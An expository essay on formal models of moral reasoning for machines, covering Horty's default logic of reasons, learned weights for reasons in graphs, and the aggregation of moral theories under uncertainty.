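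- a priority ordering $<$, where $\delta < \delta'$ means that $\delta'$ ranks higher.

The ordering is transitive and no rule ranks above itself, but some pairs of rules may have no ranking at all.

A *scenario* $S$ is any subset of $D$. We can think of $S$ as the rules an agent has decided to follow. To check whether $S$ is a sensible choice, we sort the rules in four ways. Here $\vdash$ means "logically implies", and $\text{Conc}(S)$ is the set of conclusions of the rules in $S$.

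$$\text{Triggered}(S) = \{\delta \in D : W \cup \text{Conc}(S) \vdash \text{Prem}(\delta)\}$$

$$\text{Conflicted}(S) = \{\delta \in D : W \cup \text{Conc}(S) \vdash \neg\text{Conc}(\delta)\}$$

$$\text{Defeated}(S) = \{\delta \in D : \text{for some } \delta' \in \text{Triggered}(S),\ \delta < \delta' \text{ and } W \cup \{\text{Conc}(\delta')\} \vdash \neg\text{Conc}(\delta)\}$$

$$\text{Binding}(S) = \{\delta \in \text{Triggered}(S) : \delta \notin \text{Conflicted}(S) \text{ and } \delta \notin \text{Defeated}(S)\}$$

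A rule is triggered if its premise holds, given the facts and the rules the agent already follows. A rule is conflicted if those facts and rules imply that its conclusion is false, and defeated if a higher-ranked triggered rule has an incompatible conclusion. A rule is binding if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it, so that $S = \text{Binding}(S)$. To exclude circular support, Horty also requires that the agent can reach each premise from the facts, step by step. Without this condition, if the only rule were $A \to A$ and there were no facts, the scenario containing this rule would be proper, because the rule's conclusion supplies its premise. The condition makes no difference when premises describe the situation and conclusions describe actions, as in the promise case.

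An *extension* is the set of everything that follows from $W$ and the conclusions of a proper scenario. In practical cases, it describes what the agent ought to do, not what it will do. For example, someone who has promised to come to lunch has a reason to come, which is different from evidence that they will.

### The drowning child, scenario by scenario

In the case of the promise and the drowning child, the background facts are

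$$W = \{\text{promise},\ \text{danger},\ \neg(\text{meet} \wedge \text{save})\}.$$

There are two rules, $\delta_1 = \text{promise} \to \text{meet}$ and $\delta_2 = \text{danger} \to \text{save}$, with $\delta_1 < \delta_2$. Two rules give four scenarios. Both rules are triggered in every scenario because both premises are in $W$.

| Scenario $S$ | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
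| $\emptyset$ | none | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_2$ | no |
| $\{\delta_1\}$ | $\delta_2$ | $\delta_1$ | none | no |
| $\{\delta_2\}$ | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_2$ | yes |
| $\{\delta_1, \delta_2\}$ | $\delta_1, \delta_2$ | $\delta_1$ | none | no |

An agent that follows neither rule ignores a binding one. If it follows only $\delta_1$, it follows a rule that $\delta_2$ defeats. If it follows both, its conclusions contradict the fact that it cannot both save the child and go to dinner. A contradiction implies the negation of every conclusion, so both rules are conflicted. Only $\{\delta_2\}$ contains exactly its own binding rules. Its extension contains "save" and "not meet", so saving the child is required and going to dinner is forbidden.

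The promise still counts as a reason in this result, because Horty identifies reasons with the premises of triggered rules, and $\delta_1$ remains triggered in the proper scenario although it is defeated. A machine that stores the scenario and its four lists can therefore report that there was a reason to go to dinner, and which reason defeated it.

The reference to $W$ in the definition of defeat comes from *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), which uses Horty's logic to constrain a learning agent. Horty's slides leave it out, which makes no difference in the penguin case, because "flies" and "does not fly" contradict each other without $W$. But "meet" and "save" are incompatible only because of where the canal and the restaurant are. Without $W$, $\delta_2$ would not defeat $\delta_1$, so $\{\delta_1\}$ would also be proper and the ranking would have no effect.

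You may be uncertain whether you can do both. For example, you may have reasons for and against believing that a taxi could get you to dinner in time. Nair and Horty point out that an agent must settle this question before deciding what it ought to do. Otherwise it might conclude that it ought to do both and then infer, from the principle that "ought" implies "can", that it can do both.

### When nothing ranks the reasons

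Without the ranking, nothing is defeated. The scenario $\{\delta_1\}$ therefore becomes proper, because $\delta_1$ is binding in it and $\delta_2$ is conflicted. By the same reasoning, $\{\delta_2\}$ remains proper. One extension contains "meet" and "not save", and the other contains "save" and "not meet".

This is unrealistic for a drowning child but not for other conflicts. Nair and Horty describe someone who has inadvertently promised each of two identical twins a private dinner on the same night. The promises are equally strong, so neither ranks higher. Sartre's student has two loyalties, and neither of them ranks higher either, perhaps because they cannot be compared at all. The ordering represents both cases the same way, by leaving the pair unranked.

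There are two ways to read obligations off several extensions:

- On the *conflict* reading, you ought to do whatever is in at least one extension. You ought to dine with the first twin, and you ought to dine with the second.
- On the *disjunctive* reading, you ought to do only what is in every extension. You ought to dine with one twin or the other, but there is neither a particular twin you ought to dine with nor one you ought to disappoint.

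Neither reading produces an obligation to throw Sam into a canal. One extension contains "meet Sam or throw him into a canal" and the other contains "don't meet Sam", but no extension contains both, so they can't be combined to derive that obligation. Smith's two obligations don't conflict, so they belong to a single extension, which therefore also contains alternative service.

The conflict reading fits the thought that Sartre's student will fail in a duty whatever he does. A designer who wanted to block every violation of an obligation would have trouble with it, though, because it would leave the student with no option at all. The disjunctive reading leaves two. Baum and colleagues adopt the disjunctive reading, although their agent then picks one proper scenario at random and follows it, which Horty treats as a third approach. (Their one-sentence definition appears to attach the two names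 the wrong way round.)

The disjunctive reading depends on what logicians call *floating conclusions*, which hold in every extension but for a different reason in each. Horty doubts that we should always accept them. In his example, you want to put a large deposit on a yacht, and you will lose the deposit unless you inherit half a million dollars. Your brother says that your father is leaving his money to him and your mother is leaving hers to you. Your sister says that your mother is leaving her money to her and your father is leaving his to you. Both are normally reliable. You inherit half a million in either extension, so cautious reasoning supports paying the deposit. But the siblings contradict each other, so both may be wrong. Floating conclusions seem acceptable in other cases, and Horty leaves open how to tell when they are. "Dine with one twin or the other" is also a floating conclusion,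 but it seems harmless because both promises are real, whereas at most one of the siblings' reports is true.

A theory can also have no proper scenario. This happens if one rule is to do $A$ and a higher-ranked rule is that if you do $A$, you should not do $A$. Horty suggests restricting which rules may go together, generalizing the definition, or accepting the result. A programmer who accepts it needs to be careful with the disjunctive reading, which makes everything obligatory again because every statement is trivially in all extensions when there are none.

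### Reasons for ranking reasons

So far the ranking has been given in advance. Nair and Horty list several sources for it. Information about penguins takes precedence over information about birds because it is more specific. A meteorologist's forecast outranks a passer-by's because it is more reliable, and a colonel's order outranks a major's because the colonel has more authority. We also argue about which reasons matter more, and give further reasons for our answers.

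Horty represents such arguments by letting rules have conclusions about the ranking itself. Suppose that Anna and Boris are arguing about the drowning child and there is no fixed ordering. Anna says that saving the child ranks higher because you can apologise for a missed dinner but cannot undo a death. Boris says that the promise ranks higher because nobody can rely on a person who breaks promises whenever something more important turns up. This adds two rules:

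- $\delta_3$: a death cannot be undone $\to (\delta_1 < \delta_2)$
- $\delta_4$: people need to rely on promises $\to (\delta_2 < \delta_1)$

Their conclusions conflict, because $W$ now includes the principle that two rules cannot each outrank the other. Suppose there is also a reason to take Anna's argument more seriously than Boris's, which gives a rule $\delta_5$ with the conclusion $\delta_4 < \delta_3$.

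This looks circular, because the ranking and the proper scenario each depend on the other. Horty solves this by choosing a whole scenario, deriving the ranking that its conclusions imply, and checking whether the scenario is proper under that ranking. Here only $\{\delta_2, \delta_3, \delta_5\}$ passes. The scenario $\{\delta_1, \delta_4, \delta_5\}$, which favours Boris, fails because $\delta_5$ ranks $\delta_3$ above $\delta_4$, so $\delta_4$ is defeated.

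Unlike a reasons structure, this format can represent the arguments for each ranking, but it doesn't guarantee that Anna and Boris will agree. If Boris rejects $\delta_5$ and nothing takes its place, there are again two proper scenarios, one for each of them.

### Removing a reason from consideration

A promise may fail to create an obligation because something more important outweighs it or because it was extracted by threats. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished *rebutting* a reason, by producing a stronger reason for the opposite conclusion, from *undercutting* it, which removes the reason without supporting the opposite. Suppose an object looks red, but you have taken a drug that makes everything look red. The drug gives you no reason to think the object isn't red, but how the object looks is no longer evidence of its color. Joseph Raz described a similar effect in practical reasoning,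 produced by what he called *exclusionary reasons*. In his example, Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests in choosing a school. Because of the promise, he has to disregard the fact that sending his son to a private school would undermine public education.

Horty adds a predicate $\text{Out}(\delta)$, meaning that rule $\delta$ is out of consideration, and changes the definition of triggering so that a rule that is out cannot be triggered. To represent the coerced promise, he then adds the rule $\delta_6 = \text{threats} \to \text{Out}(\delta_1)$. If your friend threatened you and there is no child, the only proper scenario is $\{\delta_6\}$, and you have no obligation to go to dinner. If there is also a child in danger, the only proper scenario is $\{\delta_2, \delta_6\}$, and you ought to save her. The verdict is the same as before, but $\delta_1$ is no longer triggered,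 so the promise is no longer a reason. The general rule about promises stays in $D$. A machine can therefore treat the same fact as a reason in one context and not in another, as Dancy insists, and still work with general rules.

Exclusions can themselves be excluded. If the drug has an antidote and you have taken it, the object's looking red is evidence again.

Several philosophers regard exclusion as an extreme form of weakening, in which a reason's strength falls to nothing. Horty once held this view, but he argues that it does not explain every case of exclusion. Suppose a captain orders you to do something, a major orders you not to, and a colonel orders you to ignore the major. You should do what the captain says. If the colonel had excluded the major's order by lowering its priority below some threshold, the captain's order, which ranks lower still, would have fallen below the threshold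 too.

On Horty's account, a weak rule can also exclude a strong one. Suppose a robot's user tells it to ignore people in the water. Even if this instruction ranks far below the rule about saving lives, a default rule that turns it into $\text{Out}(\delta_2)$ would stop the danger to the child from counting as a reason. Pollock thought that weaker considerations should not be able to exclude stronger ones. Horty defends allowing this in general but tentatively suggests that one could protect a rule by adding "and this rule is not out" to its conclusion. By his own definitions, this seems to be only a partial solution. The scenario that contains the protected rule becomes proper, but the one that contains only the instruction remains proper too, because in that scenario the protected rule is out and cannot defeat anything. A designer could instead put $\neg\text{Out}(\delta_2)$ into $W$, but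 then even a good reason could not exclude the rule.

### Building the ranking from decided cases

Nobody has written down a complete ranking of moral reasons, and it would be hard to get people to agree on one. Common-law courts handle a similar difficulty by deciding one case at a time, with each decision constraining later ones. Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed in 2022 that machines could acquire norms in the same way. Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, describes the resulting body of norms as piecemeal, distributed and responsive to particular circumstances, and discusses a robot childminder as a possible application.

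A decided case $c$ consists of the reasons present on both sides, $X$, an outcome, and the rule $r$ on which the judge based the decision. Let $U$ be a set of reasons for the losing side and $V$ a set of reasons for the winning side. According to Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, the case supports the ranking

$$U <_c V \quad \text{if and only if} \quad U \subseteq X \text{ and } \text{Prem}(r) \subseteq V.$$

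The reasons the judge relied on outrank any combination of the losing reasons that were present, and adding more reasons to the winning side does not change this.

Suppose there are two precedents, both about whether to keep an appointment:

- *First case.* You promised to meet a friend, who has travelled a long way. On the way you find a stranger with a broken ankle. The judge decides that you should stop and help, because the stranger is hurt. This ranks {promise}, {journey} and {promise, journey} below {ankle}.
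- *Second case.* You promised to meet a friend, who needs the medicine you are carrying, and again you find a stranger with a broken ankle. The judge decides that you should keep the appointment, because of the promise and the medicine. This ranks {ankle} below {promise, medicine}, and below any larger set of reasons for keeping the appointment that includes both.

In a new case, your friend has travelled a long way and also needs the medicine, and the stranger has a broken ankle. If only the first case had been decided, the new judge could go either way, because that case involved no medicine. Given the second case, the judge must decide that you should keep the appointment, because stopping for the ankle would rank {promise, journey, medicine} below {ankle}, and the second case already ranks them the other way round.

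But if the stranger is also unconscious, neither precedent settles the case. The judge may decide that you should stop, as long as the decision relies on the stranger being unconscious and not just on the ankle. That decision then becomes a precedent too.

The method depends on someone having described the cases using the right factors. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty defend a version with several layers, in which basic facts bear on intermediate factors, and these bear on the issue to be decided. Trevor Bench-Capon had argued that the intermediate layer has no role in how precedents constrain decisions. Baum and colleagues' agent also learns its reasons from case-by-case feedback. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) extends the idea to learning which obligation takes priority.

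### Objections to the ordering

One objection is that the moral content comes entirely from the ranking of reasons. If we reverse the ranking in the drowning-child example, the same definitions imply that you ought to go to dinner and let the child die. Nair and Horty accept that logic cannot determine which reasons there are, just as ordinary logic cannot determine which statements are true. A logic of reasons shows how reasons support conclusions, wherever the reasons come from. This is a good defence of the logic, but anyone building a machine still needs a source for the ranking.

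Letting reasons determine the ranking helps only up to a point, because the arguments have to stop somewhere. In the dispute between Anna and Boris, they stopped at $\delta_5$, for which nobody gave a reason. Precedents are a more promising source of rankings, since people often agree about a particular case when they could not agree on a general ranking. They also partly answer the objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that calling one duty "stronger" only restates a verdict already reached. The objection holds for the first case, where we read the ranking off the verdict, but in later cases the ranking constrains the verdict before anyone has reached it. However, the moral content then comes from the judges, and a consistent series of bad decisions constrains a machine as tightly as a consistent series of good ones.

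The other main objection is that an ordering records which of two reasons is stronger but not by how much. Nair and Horty give the example of Max, who is invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. Seeing only his aunt Olive or only his aunt Petunia wouldn't be worth the trip, but seeing both would. If the inconvenience outranks each of these reasons separately, however, it defeats both, and the ordering implies that Max ought to stay at home. By the same logic, if one reason outranks each of a thousand small promises, it defeats all of them together.

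One can add a rule for seeing both aunts and rank it above the inconvenience. Canavotto's method allows this because it ranks sets of reasons. In the second precedent, the promise and the medicine together outrank the ankle, whether or not either would alone. But a set's rank comes from a decision about the whole set and has no connection to the strength of the individual reasons in it. Nair and Horty find it implausible that Max's reason to see both aunts has nothing to do with his reasons to see each of them. They know of no successful account of how the reason to see both derives from the reasons to see each.

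Risk causes a similar problem, because the rule about saving the child has the same rank whether she is certainly drowning or might just be playing, unless someone writes separate rules for different degrees of certainty. Dargasz discusses the criticism that reason-based agents neglect consequences and their probabilities.

Giving each reason a numerical weight and adding the weights is an alternative that supports Max going to the wedding, but it can fail when reasons interact. Nair and Horty describe a patient with two symptoms. Each symptom alone suggests a disease for which drug A is the right treatment, so each is a reason to give drug A. Together they suggest a third disease, for which drug A is the wrong treatment. Adding the weights would still make the case for drug A stronger when the patient has both symptoms than when the patient has only one.

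## Giving reasons numerical weights and learning them from cases

When the numerical weights of reasons are summed, reasons that would each lose separately can win together. Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* gives the example of a bridge with a $25 toll that leads to a cinema and a restaurant. Suppose the toll counts 25 against crossing, the film counts 20 in favour and the restaurant counts 15 in favour. Neither outing alone is worth the toll, but both together are, because their combined weight is 35.

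This is the additive model of reasons, which philosophers often picture as a pair of scales, with the reasons for an act in one pan and the reasons against it in the other. Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, rejects the model but explains its appeal. It fits the experience of being pulled in different directions while making a decision. It also supports the common method in ethics of comparing two cases that differ in one respect to see whether that respect matters. If a reason's weight depended on what else was present, a result from one pair of cases might not hold for another.

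Nair points out that using numerical weights requires showing that the strength of reasons can be measured at all. Giving every reason a single number also implies that any two reasons are comparable, which Sartre's student might deny about his two loyalties.

### Adding reasons under uncertainty

A program can multiply weights by probabilities, so weights, unlike a ranking of default rules, can reflect how likely it is that the child is really drowning. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) do this for an imaginary hospital robot in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*. The robot has to work with probabilities because patients' requests don't reveal what they need, which might be a glass of water or resuscitation.

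The robot has a ranked set of moral principles, and each principle $\psi$ has a number $r(\psi)$ for its relevance. In any possible state of the world $\omega$ where a principle applies, it permits some of the options, and this gives the robot a reason for each of them. The strength of the reason is the probability of the state times the relevance of the principle. The overall strength of an option $\phi$ is the sum

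$$F(\phi) = \sum_{(\omega,\psi)} P(\omega)\, r(\psi),$$

taken over all pairs in which $\psi$ applies in $\omega$ and permits $\phi$.

Suppose that the principle about saving lives has relevance 100, the principle about promises has relevance 10, and there is a 30% chance that the child is drowning. If she is drowning, both principles apply. If she is playing, only the one about promises does. Then

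$$F(\text{save}) = 0.3 \times 100 = 30, \qquad F(\text{meet}) = 0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 10 = 10.$$

You should go into the water, and this holds whenever the chance that she is drowning is above 10%. But the framework only requires that higher-ranked principles get larger numbers, so 11 and 10 would be just as acceptable as 100 and 10. With 11 and 10, the ranking of the principles is the same, but you should go to dinner unless the chance that she is drowning is above about 91%.

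The robot also has ordinary goals, such as keeping its battery charged, and it chooses the option with the highest total of moral strength and expected utility. Baum and colleagues compare moral strength and utility to physical forces, which also add. The robot would choose an option with 18 units of moral strength and 3 of utility over one with 10 of each, but it would choose the second if it multiplied them. In the example of the child, if dinner has a utility of 25 and the rescue has none, dinner totals 35 and the rescue 30, so the robot chooses dinner. Baum and colleagues concede that nobody could verify that such a robot will always try to save a life, and they think that moral constraints should override everything else in dangerous systems such as autonomous weapons. They also leave open whether adding is the right way to combine reasons.

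### Reasons as a weighted graph

In the hospital robot, the designers supply the weights. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, propose learning them from cases where the right answer is known. They represent a situation as a graph containing the available options and the considerations that bear on them. A consideration can be:

- a *reason*, which counts for or against an option;
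- an *amplifier* or *attenuator*, which makes another consideration weigh more or less;
- an *undercutter*, which reduces another consideration's weight to zero.

Each consideration has a default weight, which is the same in every context. Its *final* weight depends on what else is present. To calculate it, the program starts from the considerations that nothing else affects and works its way towards the options, which is possible because the graphs are finite and contain no cycles. The paper defines four functions for this calculation. In the additive one, a consideration with default weight $w$ and no active undercutter has the final weight

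$$\max\left(0,\; w + \text{sum of amplifiers} - \text{sum of attenuators}\right).$$

The multiplicative function multiplies $w$ by $(1 + a)$ for each amplifier of weight $a$ and divides it by $(1 + b)$ for each attenuator of weight $b$. The other two functions are mixtures.

An option's score is the total final weight of the reasons for it minus that of the reasons against it. The options with the highest score are permitted, and all others are forbidden. If only one option is permitted, it is required.

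Suppose the danger to the child is a reason of weight 5 for saving her, and the promise is a reason of weight 2 for going to dinner. Your friend's long journey amplifies the promise with weight 1, and a lifeguard already running towards the water attenuates the danger with weight 1. The additive function gives the rescue 5 − 1 = 4 and dinner 2 + 1 = 3, so the rescue is required. The multiplicative function gives the rescue 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 and dinner 2 × 2 = 4, so dinner is required. If your friend extracted the promise by threats, the threats are an undercutter that reduces the promise's weight to zero, and the rescue is required under either function.

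The paper's example has seven considerations. You promised your mother that you would eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece wants it. She stole a toy earlier, which counts against rewarding her, but she regrets it, which weakens that reason. Your mother then sees the girl's hungry look and releases you from the promise. With the paper's weights, giving the cake away scores 4 and eating it scores 2. If your mother had not released you, both would score 4, and you could do either.

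That tie depends on the weights being round numbers. In this model, two options are both permitted only if their scores are exactly equal, which will rarely happen when weights can take any value. The model also never produces a dilemma, because at least one option always has the highest score.

### Searching for the weights

The program learns the weights but not the graph. Somebody, perhaps a professional ethicist, has to say which facts are reasons, which are modifiers and what they affect. The training data are cases described in these terms, each labeled with the options that are permitted.

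To find weights that reproduce the labels, Alcaraz and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It belongs to the *metaheuristics*, general-purpose methods that look for good solutions without guaranteeing the best one. A candidate solution is a list with one weight, between 0 and 5, for each consideration in the graph. The search works as follows:

1. It starts with ten candidates in which every weight is 2.5.
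2. It scores each candidate by the number of training cases for which its weights give exactly the labelled set of permitted options.
3. It keeps the better candidates and replaces 40% of the population with children, each of which takes the first part of its list from one parent and the rest from another.
4. It changes a randomly chosen weight to a random value.
5. It returns to step 2, for up to 100 generations.

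In the experiments, the researchers generated a large random graph with known weights and took random parts of it as cases. They used one of the four functions to calculate the permitted options, without any human labelling. They then deleted the weights and ran the search to find new ones. They used 200 cases for training and 300 for validation, each with five options.

When the graph had 50 considerations, the learned weights gave the right verdict in roughly 90% of the validation cases. With 100 considerations, accuracy was well above 80%, although the 200 training cases covered only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. The researchers also varied the function and the quality of the labels, and then skipped the learning. The table gives the average percentage of correct verdicts.

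| Function used for learning | Cases it generated itself | Cases the other functions generated | 40% of training labels randomized | No learning, every weight 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 90.3 | 94.5–95.4 | 90.6 | 62.0 |
| Multiplicative | 92.1 | 93.3–95.7 | 92.6 | 69.1 |
| First mixed | 94.7 | 92.7–95.2 | 94.7 | 72.6 |
| Second mixed | 94.6 | 93.0–95.2 | 94.2 | 72.5 |

Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that the choice of function matters less than one might think, but that the additive function may be a poor fit for moral learning. The first conclusion is plausible. With fixed weights, the functions gave different verdicts about the child and the lifeguard, but a search can choose different weights to compensate for a different function. The evidence against the additive function is weak. It did about as well as the other functions on the cases they generated, and did worse only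 on the cases it generated itself, by about three percentage points. Its results on those cases varied by more than that from run to run.

With no learning (the last column), the graph gives the right verdict in 62% to 73% of cases, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing which considerations bear on which options. The paper reports that good weights add 30 to 40 percentage points, but comparing the last column with the first suggests 22 to 28. In a real application, people would have to supply the graph, and the experiments did not test how well they can do that.

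Alcaraz and colleagues' method resists bad labels better than GenEth, an earlier system by Michael and Susan Anderson. GenEth scores each action, usually from −2 to 2, by how far it promotes or violates features such as a patient's autonomy, and it derives general principles from cases that experts have decided. These principles are easier to read than a list of weights, but someone has to remove any inconsistencies from the cases first. Alcaraz and colleagues think their method suits real-world data because it can handle bad labels, though they also say it is untested on such data and not ready for use.

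### Heat and rain

Adding weights fails for the two symptoms that together rule out drug A. It can also fail in an example Horty gives, where someone is deciding whether to go for a run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat easier to bear.

Suppose that you have some reason to jog, say your health, with weight $j$. Heat counts against jogging with weight $h$ and rain with weight $r$. Heat alone or rain alone is enough to keep you at home, but when it is both hot and raining you should jog. The weights then have to satisfy four conditions:

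1. $j > 0$ (neither heat nor rain: jog)
2. $j - h < 0$ (heat only: stay at home)
3. $j - r < 0$ (rain only: stay at home)
4. $j - h - r \geq 0$ (both: jogging is at least as good as staying at home)

By conditions 2 and 3, $h$ and $r$ are each greater than $j$, so $h + r > 2j$. By condition 4, $h + r \leq j$. Then $2j < j$, so $j$ is negative. This contradicts condition 1, so no fixed weights fit the case.

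Keeling proves the same result in a slightly different model, where the absence of rain counts as much as its presence but in the opposite direction. He also describes the result geometrically. If we draw the four kinds of weather as the corners of a square, the two in which you should jog are diagonally opposite, and no straight line can separate them from the other two.

Reasons for belief can behave in the same way. In Nair's example, John and Bill avoid each other. Learning that John is coming to a party is a reason to think that exactly one of them will come, and so is learning that Bill is coming, but learning both rules it out.

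One response is to add a conjunctive reason. Suppose $j = 2$ and $h = r = 3$, and let the fact that it is both hot and raining count 5 in favour of jogging. The total when both hold is then 2 − 3 − 3 + 5 = 1, so you should jog. This always works, because separate weights for every combination of facts can fit any set of verdicts. But then the additive model no longer rules anything out, and a machine has to learn about each combination separately.

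Another response, which Keeling attributes to several philosophers, is that the ultimate reason against jogging is discomfort, and heat and rain are only derivative reasons. Hot rain happens to cause less discomfort than heat or rain alone. Ultimate reasons may still add up even if derivative ones don't. Nair finds this approach promising, and Keeling agrees that it is not obviously ad hoc. But in a machine, another part of the program would then have to calculate discomfort from the weather, and that calculation cannot be additive.

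The graph model keeps heat and rain as reasons but lets each change the other's weight. Rain counts 3 against jogging and your reason to jog has a weight of only 2, so jogging would lose even if rain reduced the weight of the heat to zero. For jogging to win, heat must also make the rain less unpleasant, which it may well do. If each reduces the other's weight by 2.5, their final weights are 0.5 each, and jogging wins by 2 to 1. The model still adds the final weights, but a reason's contribution now depends on its context.

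A more radical view is that a reason has no default weight and that its importance varies unsystematically with context. This view also fits every case, but a machine could not use what it learned about rain in one case to judge the next. Default weights with modifiers avoid this problem, provided that the modifiers are few and someone has identified them. If an expert draws the graph for the jogging case without the modifiers, the search can match at most three of the four kinds of weather. It will still return its best weights, and a reader could not tell from them that a modifier is missing.

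Keeling doesn't think that heat and rain refute the additive model. He objects instead that it cannot represent acts that you ought to do if at least one of two factors is present as well as acts that you ought to do only if both are. He argues that no plausible modification avoids the problem. But his proof seems to depend on treating absent factors as reasons and omitting any standing reason against the act. If the toll counts 25 against crossing the bridge, attractions worth 20 and 15 justify crossing only together, while either of two attractions worth 30 justifies it alone. The heat-and-rain problem is harder to solve, because adding a standing reason to jog did not help.

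### Two weights for each reason

Much of the later work on this approach focuses more on how reasons are weighed than on how their weights are learned. It draws on the philosopher Chris Tucker's *The Weight of Reasons* (2025), which gives each reason two weights. A reason's *justifying* weight measures how well it makes an act permissible, and its *requiring* weight measures how well it makes a permissible act required. In *Toward a Principle-Based Analysis of Dual-Scale Detachment*, de Wit, Knoks and van der Torre give the example of saving your partner instead of two strangers, which seems permissible even though all lives are equally valuable. Tucker can say that your reasons for saving your partner have enough justifying weight to make this permissible, but not enough requiring weight to make it required.

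Frances Kamm's burning building case shows why one weight may not be enough. Without the café, you may either save the child or watch, so those options must have equal scores. With the café, you may either save the child or go there, so those must also have equal scores. The café and watching must then have equal scores too. But watching is forbidden when the café is an option, so it must score lower, and no fixed scores can meet all these conditions.

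In *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turn Tucker's account into a formal model and use his numbers for this case. An option is permitted if, against each alternative, its justifying weight is at least as great as the alternative's requiring weight. The wish to avoid burns has a justifying weight of 500 and no requiring weight. The child's life has 100 of each. Watching is permissible compared with the rescue (500 against 100), and the rescue is permissible compared with watching (100 against 0). But watching has no justifying weight against going to the café, which has a requiring weight of 25, so watching is forbidden when the café is available. The rescue and the café are both permitted, and their weights don't have to be exactly tied for this to hold.

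All of these numbers are stipulated. Yu and colleagues also apply the model to a judge who awards custody of a child, and they describe those weights as illustrative. They leave amplifiers and attenuators to future work. Streit's doctoral thesis, *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions* (2024), covers justifying and requiring reasons in one part and an agent that learns normative information in another. Learning two weights for each reason would mean estimating twice as many numbers, which would presumably require more cases.

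### What a learned weight means

Suppose that a search gives the promise a weight of 1.3. The search bases this weight only on how people labelled the cases that contain promises. If the labellers consistently undervalue promises, the weight will be too low to reflect how much promises matter.

The experiment with bad labels doesn't show otherwise, because its errors were random and the researchers measured accuracy against the correct answers. People's moral errors are often systematic, and in practice the people who label the training cases would probably label the validation cases too. A machine that had learned their prejudices would then score very well.

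The same labels may also fit different weights, just as the same verdicts may fit different moral theories. Suppose there are three possible reasons for keeping the dinner appointment: you promised, your friend has travelled a long way, and your friend needs the medicine you are carrying. The training data contain three cases, each with a child in danger and a different pair of these reasons, and all are labelled as cases where you must save the child. If the danger weighs 5, the labels fit whether the other reasons weigh 1 each or 2 each. In a new case with a child in danger and all three reasons, the first set of weights favours saving the child by 5 to 3, while the second favours going to dinner by 6 to 5. The search scores the two sets equally because it counts only the training cases that each gets right.

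Under the additive function, doubling every weight leaves every verdict unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter, not their absolute size. If no training case depends on a particular consideration, the search may leave its weight at 2.5 or change it to a random number. A reader of the finished list can't tell that weight from one that a hundred cases support.

The experiments measured whether the learned weights gave the right verdicts, and weights very different from the original ones could do that. A designer could run the search several times on the same cases and compare the weights. If the weight of the promise varied widely between runs, the cases would not have determined it. Even a stable weight could be wrong, because the people who labelled the cases could be wrong about promises.

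## Voting among moral theories and averaging their scores

Default rules and weighted reasons describe one moral position at a time, but a machine that serves many people has to deal with several. A popular way to handle disagreements between positions is to consider only their conclusions or the scores they give the options.

Suppose that a hospital's assistant program has to decide whether to give a patient's record to her brother. She has consented. Three positions bear on the decision:

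| Position | Credence | Score for disclosing | Score for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0.4 | +5 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0.3 | +4 | 0 |
| Confidentiality | 0.3 | −10 | 0 |

The welfare and autonomy positions favour disclosure because she consented, and the confidentiality position opposes it. A *credence* is usually a degree of belief that a position is correct. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, use the term instead for the share of people who hold the position. The two differ, because hospital staff could know that 30% of their patients hold the confidentiality position and still think it is mistaken.

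With one vote per position, disclosure wins by two to one. But this result depends on how finely someone divides the positions. If someone split confidentiality into medical, legal and religious versions, it would win by three to two. Weighting the votes by credence solves this problem, because the three versions would share the original credence of 0.3. Disclosure then wins by 0.7 to 0.3 with or without the split.

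A vote ignores how much each position has at stake. *Expected choiceworthiness*, the standard alternative in the literature on moral uncertainty, takes this into account by averaging the scores:

$$EC(a) = \sum_t c(t)\, t(a),$$

where $c(t)$ is the credence in theory $t$ and $t(a)$ is the score that $t$ gives to action $a$. For disclosure, this is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = +0.2. Withholding scores 0, so the assistant should disclose the record.

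### Matching the scales

If we double every score on the confidentiality scale, disclosure gets −10 × 2 = −20 from that position and its average falls to −2.8, so the assistant should withhold the record. Increasing the scores by only 7% would also change the answer. Yet the confidentiality position is the same, because it still ranks the options the same way and every ratio between its scores is unchanged.

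Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) demonstrate the problem in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* with a simulated trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. Their utilitarian theory counts the people harmed, and their deontological theory penalizes harm that the agent causes. They set the deontological score for diverting the trolley at −1 in one version and −10 in another. Both versions express the same preference, and nothing determines which score is comparable to a count of people harmed, but the choice strongly affected what the agent did.

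A related problem is *fanaticism*, in which a theory that hardly anyone believes determines the decision because its scores are enormous. If we give 1% credence to a position that scores disclosure at −1,000, and reduce the other credences to make room, the average drops to about −9.8.

One way to avoid a common scale is to rank the theories. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), the considerations of a higher-ranked theory take priority over those of a lower-ranked one. If confidentiality ranks first, the assistant withholds the record no matter how much good disclosing it would do. But people who disagree about confidentiality will probably disagree about this ranking too, and the assistant still needs another method to decide between theories that share a rank.

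Another way is to divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, so that every theory's scores have the same spread. This turns +5, +4 and −10 into +2, +2 and −2, and the weighted total is +0.8 for disclosure. With two options, this method always agrees with the credence-weighted vote, so doubling the confidentiality scale, or otherwise changing the size of the scores, makes no difference.

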